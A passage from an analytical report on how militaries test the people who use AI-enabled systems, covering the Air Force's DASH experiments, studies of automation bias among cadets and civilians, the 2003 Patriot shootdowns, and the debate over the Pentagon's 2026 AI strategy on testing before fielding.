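- Adapt human factors methods, such as eye tracking and reports of fatigue, to monitor systems already in service.
- Explain the results to the people who use the system or decide whether to deploy it.
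- Create standards for general-purpose AI that cover qualities such as truthfulness and usability.

The first proposal would probably have the most effect, because a contractor that must meet a target for the whole team can no longer treat confused operators as the customer's problem. It would also cause disputes, since a contractor could reasonably object to being penalised for the Army's poor training.

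Hepworth suggested that militaries share data on AI performance to build confidence in one another. Harjani was more cautious about common standards, warning that arguments over who had written them could overshadow their content. He also thought full interoperability between countries was unrealistic.

The organisers also polled the audience, about a fifth of whom worked mainly on testing. More than half agreed that human-centred testing means trying systems with operators, in the intended conditions, before use. But more people rejected than accepted the statement "Human performance is measured when using AI-enabled systems". They may have meant that this isn't part of the definition, or that it doesn't happen in practice. The poll is weak evidence for either reading without attendance figures or a clearer question.

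### Independence, obligation and publication

| | Is the evaluator independent of the buyer? | Must programmes evaluate users? | Does the public see results? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | Partly, through a much-reduced operational test office | Yes, for systems under the AI testing manual | Some, through annual reports on programmes the office oversees |
| Britain | No clear separation | Yes, though teams can adapt the rules | Rules, panel minutes and a summary of officers' statements, but apparently no user test results |
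| Australia | Unclear; the buyer leaves the department in 2027 | Unclear | Unclear |
| NATO | Unclear; members buy most equipment themselves | Unclear; a certification standard was in development in 2024 | Unclear |

Britain's obligation is broader than that of the United States, but its outside check is weaker. A British drone team could run its tests with a hand-picked crew of unusually skilled operators, and no independent body would be required to notice. The American operational test office could reject such a plan for a programme it oversaw.

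Cole and Wilkinson want Britain to introduce mandatory testing and more transparency. On paper, JSP 936 already requires much of this testing, so publishing more would probably make the bigger difference. *Laying the Groundwork* contains no figures on how many projects tested their users or what the results were. The ministry refers to the report's "recommendations", but the published version doesn't list any. According to *Supporting Resources*, the general public cannot access the toolkit that teams use to assess ethical risk.

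Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because an enemy could exploit a report that operators miss tanks under camouflage nets. But the ministry could publish how many projects tested ordinary users, and how many changed their design as a result, without revealing any weakness. Britain still presents itself abroad as a promoter of responsible military AI. In the UK Parliament's *Armed Conflict* (2026), a written answer from October, the Foreign Office cites its sponsorship of the process behind the Seoul summit and its work with NATO allies. Publishing figures on user testing would give those allies firmer evidence than a statement of principles.

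There is too little public evidence about China to answer any of the three questions. The Chinese military might test its operators thoroughly and keep the results secret, or it might hardly test them at all, and outsiders would struggle to tell which. The absence of published tests is therefore not enough to support claims that China fields AI faster because it skips this work, or that it has solved the problem.

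## What the evidence shows about people working with AI

The American military publishes some results from its experiments with people and AI. Many recent ones come from the Air Force's DASH series (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), in which companies spend two weeks in Las Vegas building software for battle managers, the personnel who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight. But most of the headline figures are for the software working alone, and studies outside the military suggest that a machine's own score often doesn't reliably predict how well a person and the machine do together.

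### The DASH rounds of 2025

In DASH 1, in April 2025, four companies and a team of military coders built tools to help American and Canadian battle managers decide what they could and should do about something on the battlefield, such as attack, rescue or resupply it. The test had a sensible design, in which the battle managers first worked through a simulated fight with their usual equipment, then faced similar but not identical scenarios with the new tools. Average decision time fell seven-fold, according to *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025).

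This figure compares performance with and without the tools, so it is direct evidence of whether they helped. However, everyone used the tools second, so practice may account for some of the gain. Having half the crews start with the tools would have controlled for this. Practice alone is unlikely to make anyone seven times faster, so the tools probably sped up decisions.

It is less clear whether the decisions improved. The software produced three times as many valid solutions as the people did, with a similar error rate, but those results are for the software working alone. The official account gives no error rate for battle managers using it.

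In DASH 2, in July 2025, seven teams of developers built software to pick the best available weapon system for a target. The software answered in under ten seconds and produced 30 times as many options as people working without it, with similar accuracy, according to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025). The final demonstrations also compared people with and without the software on speed, quantity and quality, and the 711th Human Performance Wing collected data on operators' performance and workload. The Air Force does not appear to have published those results in any detail, and the figures above describe the software's output.

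Even the gain in speed depends on how it is measured. Major General Robert Claude said that people produced three plans in about 16 minutes, while the software produced ten in about eight seconds, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). By those figures, the software was 120 times faster in total time, or 400 times faster per plan. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the Air Force team behind the experiments, put the gain at sixteen-fold in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025).

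The figures of 120 and 400 leave out the time a person needs to check the plans. If checking took one minute per plan, the gain per plan would shrink from 400-fold to about fivefold, which would still be a great help in a fight.

Claude said that some of the plans were not completely viable, and gave the example of software that proposed infrared-guided weapons in cloudy weather (*Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, Air & Space Forces Magazine). A battle manager must know both the weather and how the weapon finds its target to catch that error, so such a plan is much harder to reject than one with a missing aircraft.

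The number of options makes checking harder. Two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions for roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. About 70% of one company's recommendations were valid, although a single fix would have raised that to over 90%. At 70%, a list of 300 would contain about 90 invalid options. The tools ranked their options, so a battle manager could look at just the first few. Data on how often the top option was invalid, and how often battle managers accepted it anyway, would help evaluators judge the tools in use.

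In September 2025, DASH 3 compared software with people at writing whole courses of action, such as a long-range strike or moving aircraft to another base. Operators from the United States, Canada and Britain took part. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the software was up to 90% faster than traditional methods. With the best tool, 97% of the plans were viable and tactically valid. People took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans met that standard.

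The 48% figure is a poor guide to how well military planners usually do. Ohlund said in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* that the organisers had deliberately chosen unfamiliar problems, such as protecting a disabled Navy ship, and put the operators under stress. Most of the operators had trained for air operations, and one was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. They also had to absorb about 20 pages of briefing documents, and forgot or misremembered some details.

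The software received the same documents, but the developers of the best tool had first put all the data into a common format, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written passages. The 97% score therefore reflects both the tool and the work of developers who had time to prepare its inputs. A headquarters that receives new spreadsheets during a war may not have anyone to do that work.

The comparison is also between the best of several tools and people in general. A fairer test would compare the best tool with the best crew, or the average tool with the average crew. The simulation also did not fully include weather, which staff added by hand as events such as airfield closures. The infrared mistake from DASH 2 might therefore have been less likely to occur, or to count against a plan.

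None of this disproves the machine's lead. The gap between 97% and 48% is large, and people in real wars do face unfamiliar problems under stress. But the result compares a machine with people working alone, so it does not show how many good plans the same people would have produced with the tool.

Battle managers could have done considerably worse than the tool. If they replaced 30 of every 100 machine plans at random with their own, which were viable 48% of the time, about 82% of the final plans would be viable. If they changed only the three bad plans in every 100, they could get close to 100%. One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, described some of the outputs as "about 80% solutions" and said that working with them had increased her trust. Her account suggests that people were revising the plans, but it doesn't show whether their changes helped.

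Writing a course of action is also just one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for producing an executable plan. If a machine got each step right 97% of the time, and the errors were independent, only about 67% of plans would be free of errors. People working between the steps might catch many of the mistakes, and how many they caught would matter as much as the score of any one tool.

### The 2026 rounds

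In May 2026, the Air Force's MASH experiment (the M stands for "Multi") combined tools from different companies for the three tasks that DASH had tested separately. Space Force members took part alongside Air Force battle managers. In *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, Henley quotes Captain Adam Sochia, who said that his team could now finish five or six taskings in the 50 minutes to an hour that one had taken a week earlier.

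This compares people with and without the tools, but it is one officer's account, and his team had also practiced for a week. He called the options "accurate" without giving an error rate. Ohlund said in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) that the analysis was ongoing and that early trends resembled those in the earlier rounds.

Another DASH took place in July, judging by the date on a photograph in the U.S. Air Force's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* (2026). Its design looks better suited to the question. Software recorded how crews performed in baseline runs and in runs with the companies' tools, and gave developers and operators the results immediately (Henley, *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*). *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) reports the conclusion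 that a well-designed human-machine team can free up an operator's mental resources. The data may well support this, but the September announcement contained no performance figures.

| Round | Published result | What it compares |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Decision time fell seven-fold | People with tools and people alone |
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Three times as many valid solutions, similar error rate | Software and people alone |
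| DASH 2, July 2025 | Answers in under ten seconds, 30 times as many options, similar accuracy | Software and people alone |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | Up to 90% faster; 97% of plans viable against 48% | Software and people alone; the 97% is for the best tool |
| MASH, May 2026 | Five or six taskings in the time of one | People with tools and the same people a week earlier, by one officer's account |
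| DASH, July 2026 | No figures | People with tools and people alone |

The Air Force does not appear to have said how many battle managers took part in any of these rounds. If only five crews took part, one unusually quick crew could have changed the average a lot. Outsiders can't calculate a margin of error for the seven-fold figure or the 48% without knowing how many people took part.

### When people improve on the machine

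Civilian researchers have much more often measured how well people and AI perform together. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The participants included doctors, students and people recruited online.

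One of the studies they describe shows why an AI's accuracy alone can be a misleading guide to how well people will perform with it. The researchers used the same interface, participant pool and AI accuracy for different tasks. When the task was spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and the two together 69%. When it was classifying pictures of birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people alone were right 81% of the time and the two together 90%.

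The combined scores differed by 21 percentage points, because people made the AI's results worse on hotel reviews and much better on birds.

Vaccaro and colleagues found the same pattern across their whole collection of studies. They measured differences with Hedges' g, the gap between two averages in standard deviations, which lets researchers compare results on different scales, such as accuracy scores and quality ratings. The combination beat both people and AI by 0.46 where people alone did better than the AI alone, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 where the AI did better.

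The explanation offered in the meta-analysis is that people who are good at a task can also tell when the AI is wrong. Someone who knows birds will notice a bad label, but a person who is almost guessing about hotel reviews has no good way to choose between their own guess and the AI's, so they will overrule it about as readily when it is right as when it is wrong. This is plausible, but the meta-analysis did not test it.

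On average, combinations of people and AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23). For a weapon that requires human judgement, the improvement over people alone may be the more relevant result, since the person cannot be left out. The comparison with the better of the two still shows how much accuracy is lost between the machine's answer and the person's decision.

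Almost 98% of the variation in how combinations compared with the better of the human or the AI alone came from differences between the experiments rather than chance, so the average of −0.23 is not a reliable estimate for any particular military system. The kind of task made a significant difference. Combinations did worse when the task was to choose from a fixed set of options (−0.27) and better when it was to create something open-ended, such as a text or picture (0.19), though that gain could have been chance. Telling people how confident the AI was, or explaining its answer, made no significant difference to how the combination performed.

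Picking a weapon from those available in DASH 2 is a choice from a fixed set, so the meta-analysis would suggest that an operator with the tool would do worse than either the operator or the tool alone, whichever is better. Its findings conflict for DASH 3. Writing a course of action is closer to a creative task, which would suggest a gain, but the best tool also did far better than the people, which would suggest a loss. The civilian evidence can't settle which effect would be larger; that would require measuring operators as they work with the tool.

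The meta-analysis is also becoming dated, because the AI in those experiments was much weaker than today's. Models now outperform people on many more tasks. If the old pattern still holds, more military work will resemble the hotel-review task, where people working with AI do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone.

This finding may not hold for other ways of working with AI. In more than 95% of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the task in advance, and they found a small gain that was not statistically significant. Working with a current model that does most of a job, with a person's help on one part, could be quite different from working with an AI that labels a picture of a bird.

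### Who follows wrong advice

People also vary in how readily they accept a machine's advice, which is another reason the machine's score alone is not enough. Horowitz and Kahn studied this in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, going by the shape of its wings and tail. They then usually received a recommendation and could change their answer.

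The researchers told participants that the recommendation came from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", and that this source had either been extensively tested or was still being tested. No AI was used, and the researchers chose at random whether the advice was right or wrong and attached the label. The experiment shows how people react to being told that advice comes from AI. Better models do not make that result obsolete, but changing attitudes might, since the researchers ran the survey in 2022, when few people had used a chatbot.

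People with a little knowledge and experience of AI were the most likely to change an answer after AI advice, with an estimated chance of 25%. The chance was 20% among those with the least knowledge and experience and 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn argue that beginners know enough to be impressed by AI but not enough to see its limits. If so, a short introductory course could make some operators rely on AI more than they should.

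The curve is less reliable than it looks. It is based on every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right, so the most knowledgeable people may have been better at spotting bad advice, or they may just have been more stubborn. There were also few people at the top of the scale, as only 25 of the roughly 9,000 answered both of the quiz questions about AI correctly.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the most relevant recent study, repeated the experiment with future officers. Of the 529 cadets invited at West Point, the US Army's academy, 236 took part in May 2025. The researchers compared the cadets with the 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger.

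Kahn and colleagues' main comparison of cadets and civilians covers the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the AI's advice. After adjusting for age, sex, knowledge of AI and practice scores, they estimated that cadets followed wrong advice 8.3% of the time (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%) and civilians 18.2% (15.0% to 21.3%). The intervals do not overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

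Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI helped, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. A simpler possible explanation is that the cadets were better at identifying aircraft. In the practice rounds, they identified 77% correctly and the civilians 52%, which is about what guessing would produce with only two possible answers. Someone who can't tell the aircraft apart has little reason to stick to an answer when advice contradicts it, whatever they think of AI.

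Adjusting statistically for practice scores should remove some of this effect, but five practice aircraft are too few to measure anyone's skill precisely. The groups also differed in other ways. All the cadets were at an American academy, while the civilians came from nine countries and had answered three years earlier, before most people had tried generative AI. The finding that these cadets rarely followed bad advice is fairly solid, but the reason is still unclear.

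The study also reports that cadets rejected correct advice about as often as civilians did, in 44.4% and 45.1% of cases respectively. These rates probably don't show a serious aversion to algorithms. The cadets received AI advice in 516 of the easier rounds, and it should have been correct in about half of them, or 258. The study counts 229 rejections of correct advice, which would be almost 90% of those 258 rounds.

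Cadets who were right 77% of the time in practice would usually have had the correct answer before they saw any advice. Correct advice would then have matched their answer, leaving them nothing to change. The count of rejections appears to include these cases, so it combines people who agreed with the machine and people who rejected its advice. Kahn and colleagues caution that their measure can't fully separate distrust from confidence in one's first answer. A better measure would use only the rounds in which a participant began with a wrong answer and received correct advice.

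The cadets changed their answers more often when told the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5% of rounds) than when told that testing was still under way (4.6%). For civilians, the figures were nearly the same, at 11.7% and 11.4%. Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made almost no difference to the cadets.

Trusting an adviser more because it is described as tested is reasonable if the description is accurate. In this experiment, the description was uninformative because the "tested" adviser was wrong just as often. In a real unit, hearing that a classifier has passed its tests may lead officers to check it less, including in places where nobody tested it.

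People stop looking for a machine's mistakes when they almost never see one, which adds to that concern. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people missed significantly more errors when a machine was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied.

A more accurate tool will usually be better overall, even if its users catch a smaller share of its errors. If a tool makes 30 errors in 100 cases and its users catch 60% of them, 12 remain. If a better tool makes only three errors and its users catch just 10%, 2.7 remain. But a small improvement in accuracy can increase the number of errors that get through. If an update reduces a tool's errors from five in 100 cases to four, and users who used to catch half of them now catch only a fifth, the number remaining rises from 2.5 to 3.2.

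None of these studies measured how accurately soldiers and a current AI model perform a realistic military task together, and no published study appears to have done so. The cadets are the closest to the right participants, but their adviser was imaginary. The DASH crews used real software, but the Air Force has published little about how accurate they were with it.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

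The 2003 invasion of Iraq showed what can happen when crews learn to rely on a machine that is usually right. American Patriot air defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in separate incidents, killing three people.

On 23 March, a Patriot system classified a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Patriot crew fired, killing both airmen. On 2 April, a US Navy F/A-18 pilot died after the system misclassified his aircraft as a ballistic missile. Patriot's identification system is supposed to help prevent such errors by sending a signal to an aircraft and checking for the reply a friendly one should give.

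The British board of inquiry, whose findings the Ministry of Defence published in 2004, found several causes of the Tornado's loss. The system's criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile were too broad for the threat in Iraq, and the aircraft's identification equipment had probably failed. The system's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They were fully trained but had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training had focused on generic threats rather than on recognising false alarms.

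In the United States, a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reached a similar view in 2005. It found that Patriot's operating procedures were largely automatic and that crews had been trained to trust the software. Horowitz and Kahn describe the two shootdowns as a cascade of human and machine failures, in which an automated aid made an error and the established practice was to favour the automated settings.

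The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had little time, had little contrary evidence to ignore, and did roughly what the Army had taught it to do. People often cite the Patriot incidents as examples of automation bias, which puts too much of the blame on the crews. Kahn and colleagues also argue that if procedures tell personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy justifies, the fault lies with the organisation's decisions and not with a bias in the individual operator.

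The Patriot case is also a reason to be less optimistic about the West Point study. Military training may have helped the cadets resist bad advice, but the Patriot crews' training encouraged them to accept it. Training can teach people how a machine fails or teach them to act quickly on its reports, and these may have opposite effects.

Crews can be wrong to trust an accurate air defence system's alarms when friendly aircraft far outnumber enemy missiles. For example, a system might recognise every missile but mistake one friendly aircraft in 1,000 for a missile. Over a campaign with 10,000 friendly flights and ten enemy missiles, it would raise ten correct alarms and ten false ones. It would classify 99.9% of the objects correctly, but if a crew fired at every alarm, half its targets would be friendly aircraft.

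The same crew might never see a false alarm in training, because only about one in ten exercises with ten simulated missiles and 100 friendly aircraft would produce one. After several such exercises, the crew would have good reason to believe that an alarm always means a missile, and its experience would not have prepared it for the war.

Teaching crews to doubt automated systems would also have been risky. In 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected what it showed.

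## Whether to study human use before deployment

The Patriot crews accepted wrong outputs, and the Vincennes crew rejected a correct one. Watching ordinary crews use each system before deployment might have revealed these problems, but it would have taken time, and the Pentagon's leaders now argue that delay is dangerous. Supporters of early study make four claims, about cost, harm, responsibility and adoption, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

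### The claims for early study

One argument for studying human use before deployment is that a poor division of work between people and machines is expensive to fix late. *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems* (Singh and Szajnfarber, 2025) argues that testers have focused on the technology and should also examine how it fits with its operators. Its evidence is a simulation in which a drone scans a road for mines, a person or an AI judges whether each stretch is clear, and a person or an AI picks the route for an uncrewed vehicle. The AI is faster, but its performance varies more between types of terrain. In the simulation, encountering a bomb reduced the person's trust in the AI.

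Singh and Szajnfarber compared arrangements in which a person had to approve an AI's choices, the AI could override the person, or the two split the work by terrain. Some of these combinations scored outside the range between the person alone and the AI alone. Using a larger map with the same density of bombs also greatly changed how some arrangements compared with others. Testers therefore can't predict how a team will do by testing its members separately, or assume that an arrangement that works in one place will work in another.

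The differences were statistically significant, but researchers can easily achieve significance in a simulation by running more trials, and the simulated people were sets of rules. The study supports testing the arrangement at some point, but it doesn't show that testing it early saves money.

The cost argument is stronger for staffing than for software, because a contractor can improve a screen with an update, while additional operators have to be recruited and trained. Suppose the drone's camera picks up 12 vehicles a minute and an operator needs ten seconds to check each label. Each minute of video then takes two minutes to check, so each ground station needs two operators. If the Army learns this before it buys 200 stations, it can recruit more people or require checks only on doubtful labels. If it learns this afterwards, it will have 200 operators who can check only half the labels,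 and it will need another 200 to check the rest.

More evidence supports the claim that users who misjudge a system cause harm that model tests miss. In the civilian experiments, AI with the same accuracy led to very different results depending on what its users knew. In a military example, DARPA's autonomous dogfighting program easily beat a human pilot in simulation, but when DARPA put it in a real aircraft, the test pilots on board kept switching it off. Josh Wallin, of the think tank CNAS, says in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics* that they were reacting to the same novel behaviour that had excited people in the simulation. The pilots may have been right to switch it off, or they may have stopped safe and effective manoeuvres. Either way, nobody could have predicted their reaction from the simulator scores.

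Critics of military AI often cite a much worse case, the American missile strike that killed more than 150 people at a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026, but it is weak evidence for this claim. Albergotti (2026) reports in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that analysts had missed signs of the school in satellite images and public sources, or had failed to add it to the targeting database. According to Just Security, a preliminary military inquiry also blamed outdated target data, and officials thought AI was unlikely to have caused the error.

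Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that AI still contributed, by turning faulty intelligence into decisions faster and leaving fewer opportunities to verify it. That is possible, but the public evidence doesn't establish it. Given this case, a useful test would be to hide some outdated targets in a list and count how many the reviewers find at wartime speed. The military should probably run that test whether or not AI compiled the list.

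The argument about responsibility is that commanders can't fairly answer for tools they haven't been shown to understand. They don't need to know how a model works inside, since they already answer for missiles whose guidance software they couldn't explain. But they do know roughly how accurate those missiles are and when they fail. The equivalent for a classifier would be a finding such as "in forest, crews accept one wrong label in three", which requires a test with crews.

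Without such a statement, punishing a commander for a wrong strike would leave the next commander just as ignorant. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* similarly warns that calling the strike "human error" can draw attention away from the wider targeting process. This is a good reason to give commanders the results of user tests, but it doesn't require long research projects.

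Finally, supporters say that well-founded trust speeds adoption. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, argue that operators bypass tools they don't trust, so skipping evaluation defeats the purpose of deploying quickly. GenAI.mil attracted millions of users without any published study of how well they worked with it, so staff don't need proof before they try a chatbot, but DARPA's test pilots were much less willing to go along with a program flying their aircraft. The claim is probably true of dangerous equipment and mostly false of office software. It also applies only to good tools, since an honest test of a bad one ought to slow its adoption.

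### The January 2026 strategy

The main statement of the opposing view is the AI strategy the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January. In it, Hegseth described military AI as a race and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He didn't define alignment, which usually means how closely a system's behaviour matches what people intend.

Hegseth ordered the CDAO to get the newest models to users within 30 days of public release, and made this a primary criterion for buying models. He listed test and evaluation among the areas where the department must eliminate "blockers". He also created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement not in statute. In a speech three days later, he said the department would treat such barriers as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences", according to Lopez's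 *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

The board could greatly affect user evaluation, because the most specific requirements for testing with users come from the department's own orders. On a plain reading, it could waive the testing manual's requirement to check whether users can predict a system's actions. The weapons directive has its own waiver procedure, so the board may have less power there. It is unclear whether the board has waived any tests with users.

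The board can't waive laws, but the department can fail to carry them out. Kane and Chaudhry report that Congress used the fiscal 2026 defence act to authorise a testing sandbox, a cross-functional evaluation team and a governance subcommittee for AI. By August 2026, the department had missed the deadlines for all three and had set up none of them.

The strategy also redefines Responsible AI, which until then had meant putting the five ethical principles into practice. Hegseth's version mainly requires that models be free of ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers and of vendors' usage policies that could limit lawful military applications. In his speech, he summed up Responsible AI as "objectively truthful AI capabilities", used securely and within the law, and said the days of "equitable AI" were gone.

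The new definition changes what an evaluator would look for. The principle of equity also applied to technical faults such as unrepresentative training images. Officials who drop the word might also stop checking for those faults, although a commander who wanted accurate labels would presumably want to keep the check. The new definition also has no equivalent of traceability, the principle that covers users' understanding. A model can be truthful and still mislead someone who misunderstands it, as the school bus classifier does.

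The strategy did not expressly repeal the 2020 principles, but it required the CDAO to align all existing AI policy guidance with the new directives. In October 2026, GAO still described Responsible AI as the way the department implements those principles. A programme manager could therefore reasonably be unsure which definition applies.

### The case for fielding first

The strongest argument for fielding first is that delay leaves troops without useful tools. Annett and Giordano report in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* that Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, says it has historically deployed too little AI. Delay may also harm civilians. Albergotti argues that AI could have found the school in Minab with a closer look at satellite images or a simple internet search. If so, slow adoption might have contributed to the deaths there.

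A user test is sometimes worth the delay, even in wartime. Suppose a new warning tool would save four soldiers a month. Delaying it for a week to test it with crews would lead to about one death. If the test had a 10% chance of finding a fixable flaw that would otherwise kill 20 people, it would save two lives on average, more than the delay would lose. If the chance were only 2%, it would save 0.4 lives on average, and the commander should field the tool at once. In peacetime, the same delay would do almost no harm unless a war started during it. Neither side appears to have published estimates like these for a real system.

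User tests are also a small part of the delays that frustrate Pentagon leaders. GAO found in June 2025 that 79 major weapon programmes expected to take about 12 years, on average, to deliver an initial capability. Two weeks of testing with crews would be about 0.3% of that time. For software, Kane and Chaudhry say that getting security approval to run a system on a government network can take 12 to 18 months. They want faster, provisional approvals, but would keep a separate, independent check of whether the system does what its vendor claims. This seems right, because a faster security review saves months without reducing what anyone learns about the users.

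Another argument is that models change faster than anyone can test them. Hegseth said in his speech that the department's old approach wrongly assumed that technology moves "in a linear way", according to The Washington Times (2026). Jack Shanahan, the former head of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, told the CNAS audience that updates may come within hours or days, and that a model that isn't updated during a war could be worse than no AI at all. If a full test takes six months and a model is replaced after four, requiring the full test for each version means troops never get a current one.

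Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute draws the opposite conclusion from the same mismatch. In the institute's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*, she points out that testing and risk assessment usually take much longer than the department's contracts with four frontier AI companies allowed.

Both sides are partly right, because some findings last longer than others. The number of labels an operator can check in a minute doesn't depend much on the model's version, but the types of vehicle the model mislabels may change with every update. Testers could study the first kind of question thoroughly once and repeat short tests for the second. Shanahan suggested training people to test AI within military units, so that updates wouldn't always have to go back to a central facility in wartime. He also warned that if the military rushes systems into the field to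 beat China, it might discover on the battlefield that they don't work.

Testers could also speed up some of their procedures. Wallin (2025) points out that tests of uncrewed systems put lives at risk in different ways from tests of crewed ones, and recommends that safety policies reflect this to make testing more efficient. In War on the Rocks (2025), two former directors of the operational test office call for a modernised test organisation that combines new technology with human expertise, so defenders of testing don't necessarily want to return to the old pace.

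Supporters of fielding first also say that real use reveals things that trials can't. Hegseth wants "continuous field experimentation", in which operators get a tool, developers gather feedback "within days not years", and updates follow quickly. The eye disease system did well in controlled tests but failed in Thai clinics, which shows why this approach is attractive.

Field experiments work only if someone measures the right things, and operators can't report mistakes they haven't noticed. Hegseth ordered the CDAO to create metrics for usage and mission impact, and said they would be the main basis for deciding which tools keep their funding. If "impact" means plans produced per hour, a tool that quickly produces convincing errors will get more money. Metrics that include the errors users missed could be better evidence than most laboratory studies.

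The department could also get much of the benefit of real use from exercises, where mistakes don't kill anyone. DOT&E already collects data from exercises and wants its testers involved early so that systems have the instruments to record it. The lead projects among the strategy's own experiments were due to give their first demonstrations to users by July 2026. Kane and Chaudhry report that the department missed this deadline and had said nothing about the projects' status by mid-August.

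The last argument concerns who decides how the military uses AI. The Pentagon holds that an elected government should decide what its armed forces may do, within the law, and many people who favour early testing could agree with that. The background is a dispute with Anthropic, which wanted to limit the use of its models for fully autonomous warfare and domestic surveillance. Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts within 180 days. In its June memorandum, the White House told agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its AI policies. Those policies bar vendors from being able to disable a system that troops depend on.

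A use can be lawful and still go badly if operators misunderstand the tool, so this argument isn't really an objection to studying users. If anything, removing a vendor's limits increases the need for tests, because those limits are a crude safeguard and without them the government relies more on its own checks. Kane and Chaudhry say the department is choosing vendors with fewer limits when it can't independently verify their products.

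Under the memorandum, agencies must ensure that vendors can't materially change a system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This could help testers considerably if officials told them about the changes, because they wouldn't have to infer from puzzling results that a model had changed.

### Evaluation after fielding

Even a thorough early study can't show how people will use a tool a year later, so both sides have reason to want evaluation to continue. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by CDAO staff, is a proposal for combining speed with rigour. Before fielding a system, developers would document how people are likely to use and misuse it, and gather evidence that its risks are acceptable. Afterwards, they would monitor it, collect operators' feedback, investigate incidents, and reassess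 it at regular intervals and after major changes.

For users, this means three main jobs, of which logging is the simplest. A useful log for the drone's classifier would record each label, the model's version, how long the operator looked at the label, and whether they accepted it. Someone would then have to find out what a sample of the vehicles really were, because the log alone would not show how many of the accepted labels were wrong.

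After an update, testers would repeat the user tests. The repeat tests can be small if the aim is to find common misunderstandings. If 30% of operators wrongly think the new model has an "unknown" label, a random group of ten has about a 97% chance of including at least one of them. If only 2% think so, the chance is about 18%, so small tests are poor at ruling out rare mistakes.

The third job is watching for unplanned uses. Suppose an intelligence section starts pasting reports into an office assistant and asking it which buildings to strike first. Nobody approved or tested the assistant for targeting, but the extra use would make its usage figures look very good. Evaluators could look for such cases by sampling requests, or by asking why a unit has suddenly started using the tool at night. In GAO's survey, three of ten components didn't know whether they would continuously monitor their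 systems' outputs, so some may not be ready to look for unplanned uses.

Monitoring after deployment can replace some of the study done beforehand. Boredom, shortcuts and other habits take months to develop, so monitoring gives better evidence about them than a short trial does. It can replace most of the early study if a tool's mistakes do little harm and are easy to spot, but not if the first serious mistake may kill someone.

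The pace of a modern air campaign makes this worse. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that the United States used the Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sources, to identify priority targets and help choose weapons in its 2026 campaign against Iran. Kane and Chaudhry count 13,000 strikes over 38 days, or about 340 a day. At that rate, feedback that took three days would arrive after about 1,000 strikes. If one strike in 500 involved an error that a user test could have caught, about two such errors would already have happened.

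Some errors never produce any feedback. If a missile destroys a vehicle in enemy territory, nobody may ever check whether it was a troop carrier. The log would record an accepted label and a successful strike. Kane and Chaudhry say that nobody can tell how many of Maven's identifications in the Iran campaign were correct. If that is true, the military learned much more from the campaign about how fast it can work with AI than about how well.

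### A graded rule

The two sides would disagree less if the amount of early evidence required depended on what could go wrong. Wallin said at the CNAS event that the military should test a personnel tool very differently from a weapon and risks moving too slowly if it lumps them together. Kapusta and colleagues define risk as the severity of a mishap combined with its likelihood, but nobody knows the likelihood very well before a tool is in use. Officials can still judge in advance how bad a mistake could be, whether people can reverse it, and how long they have to check the output.

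| Tool | Worst likely harm | Reversible? | Time to check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
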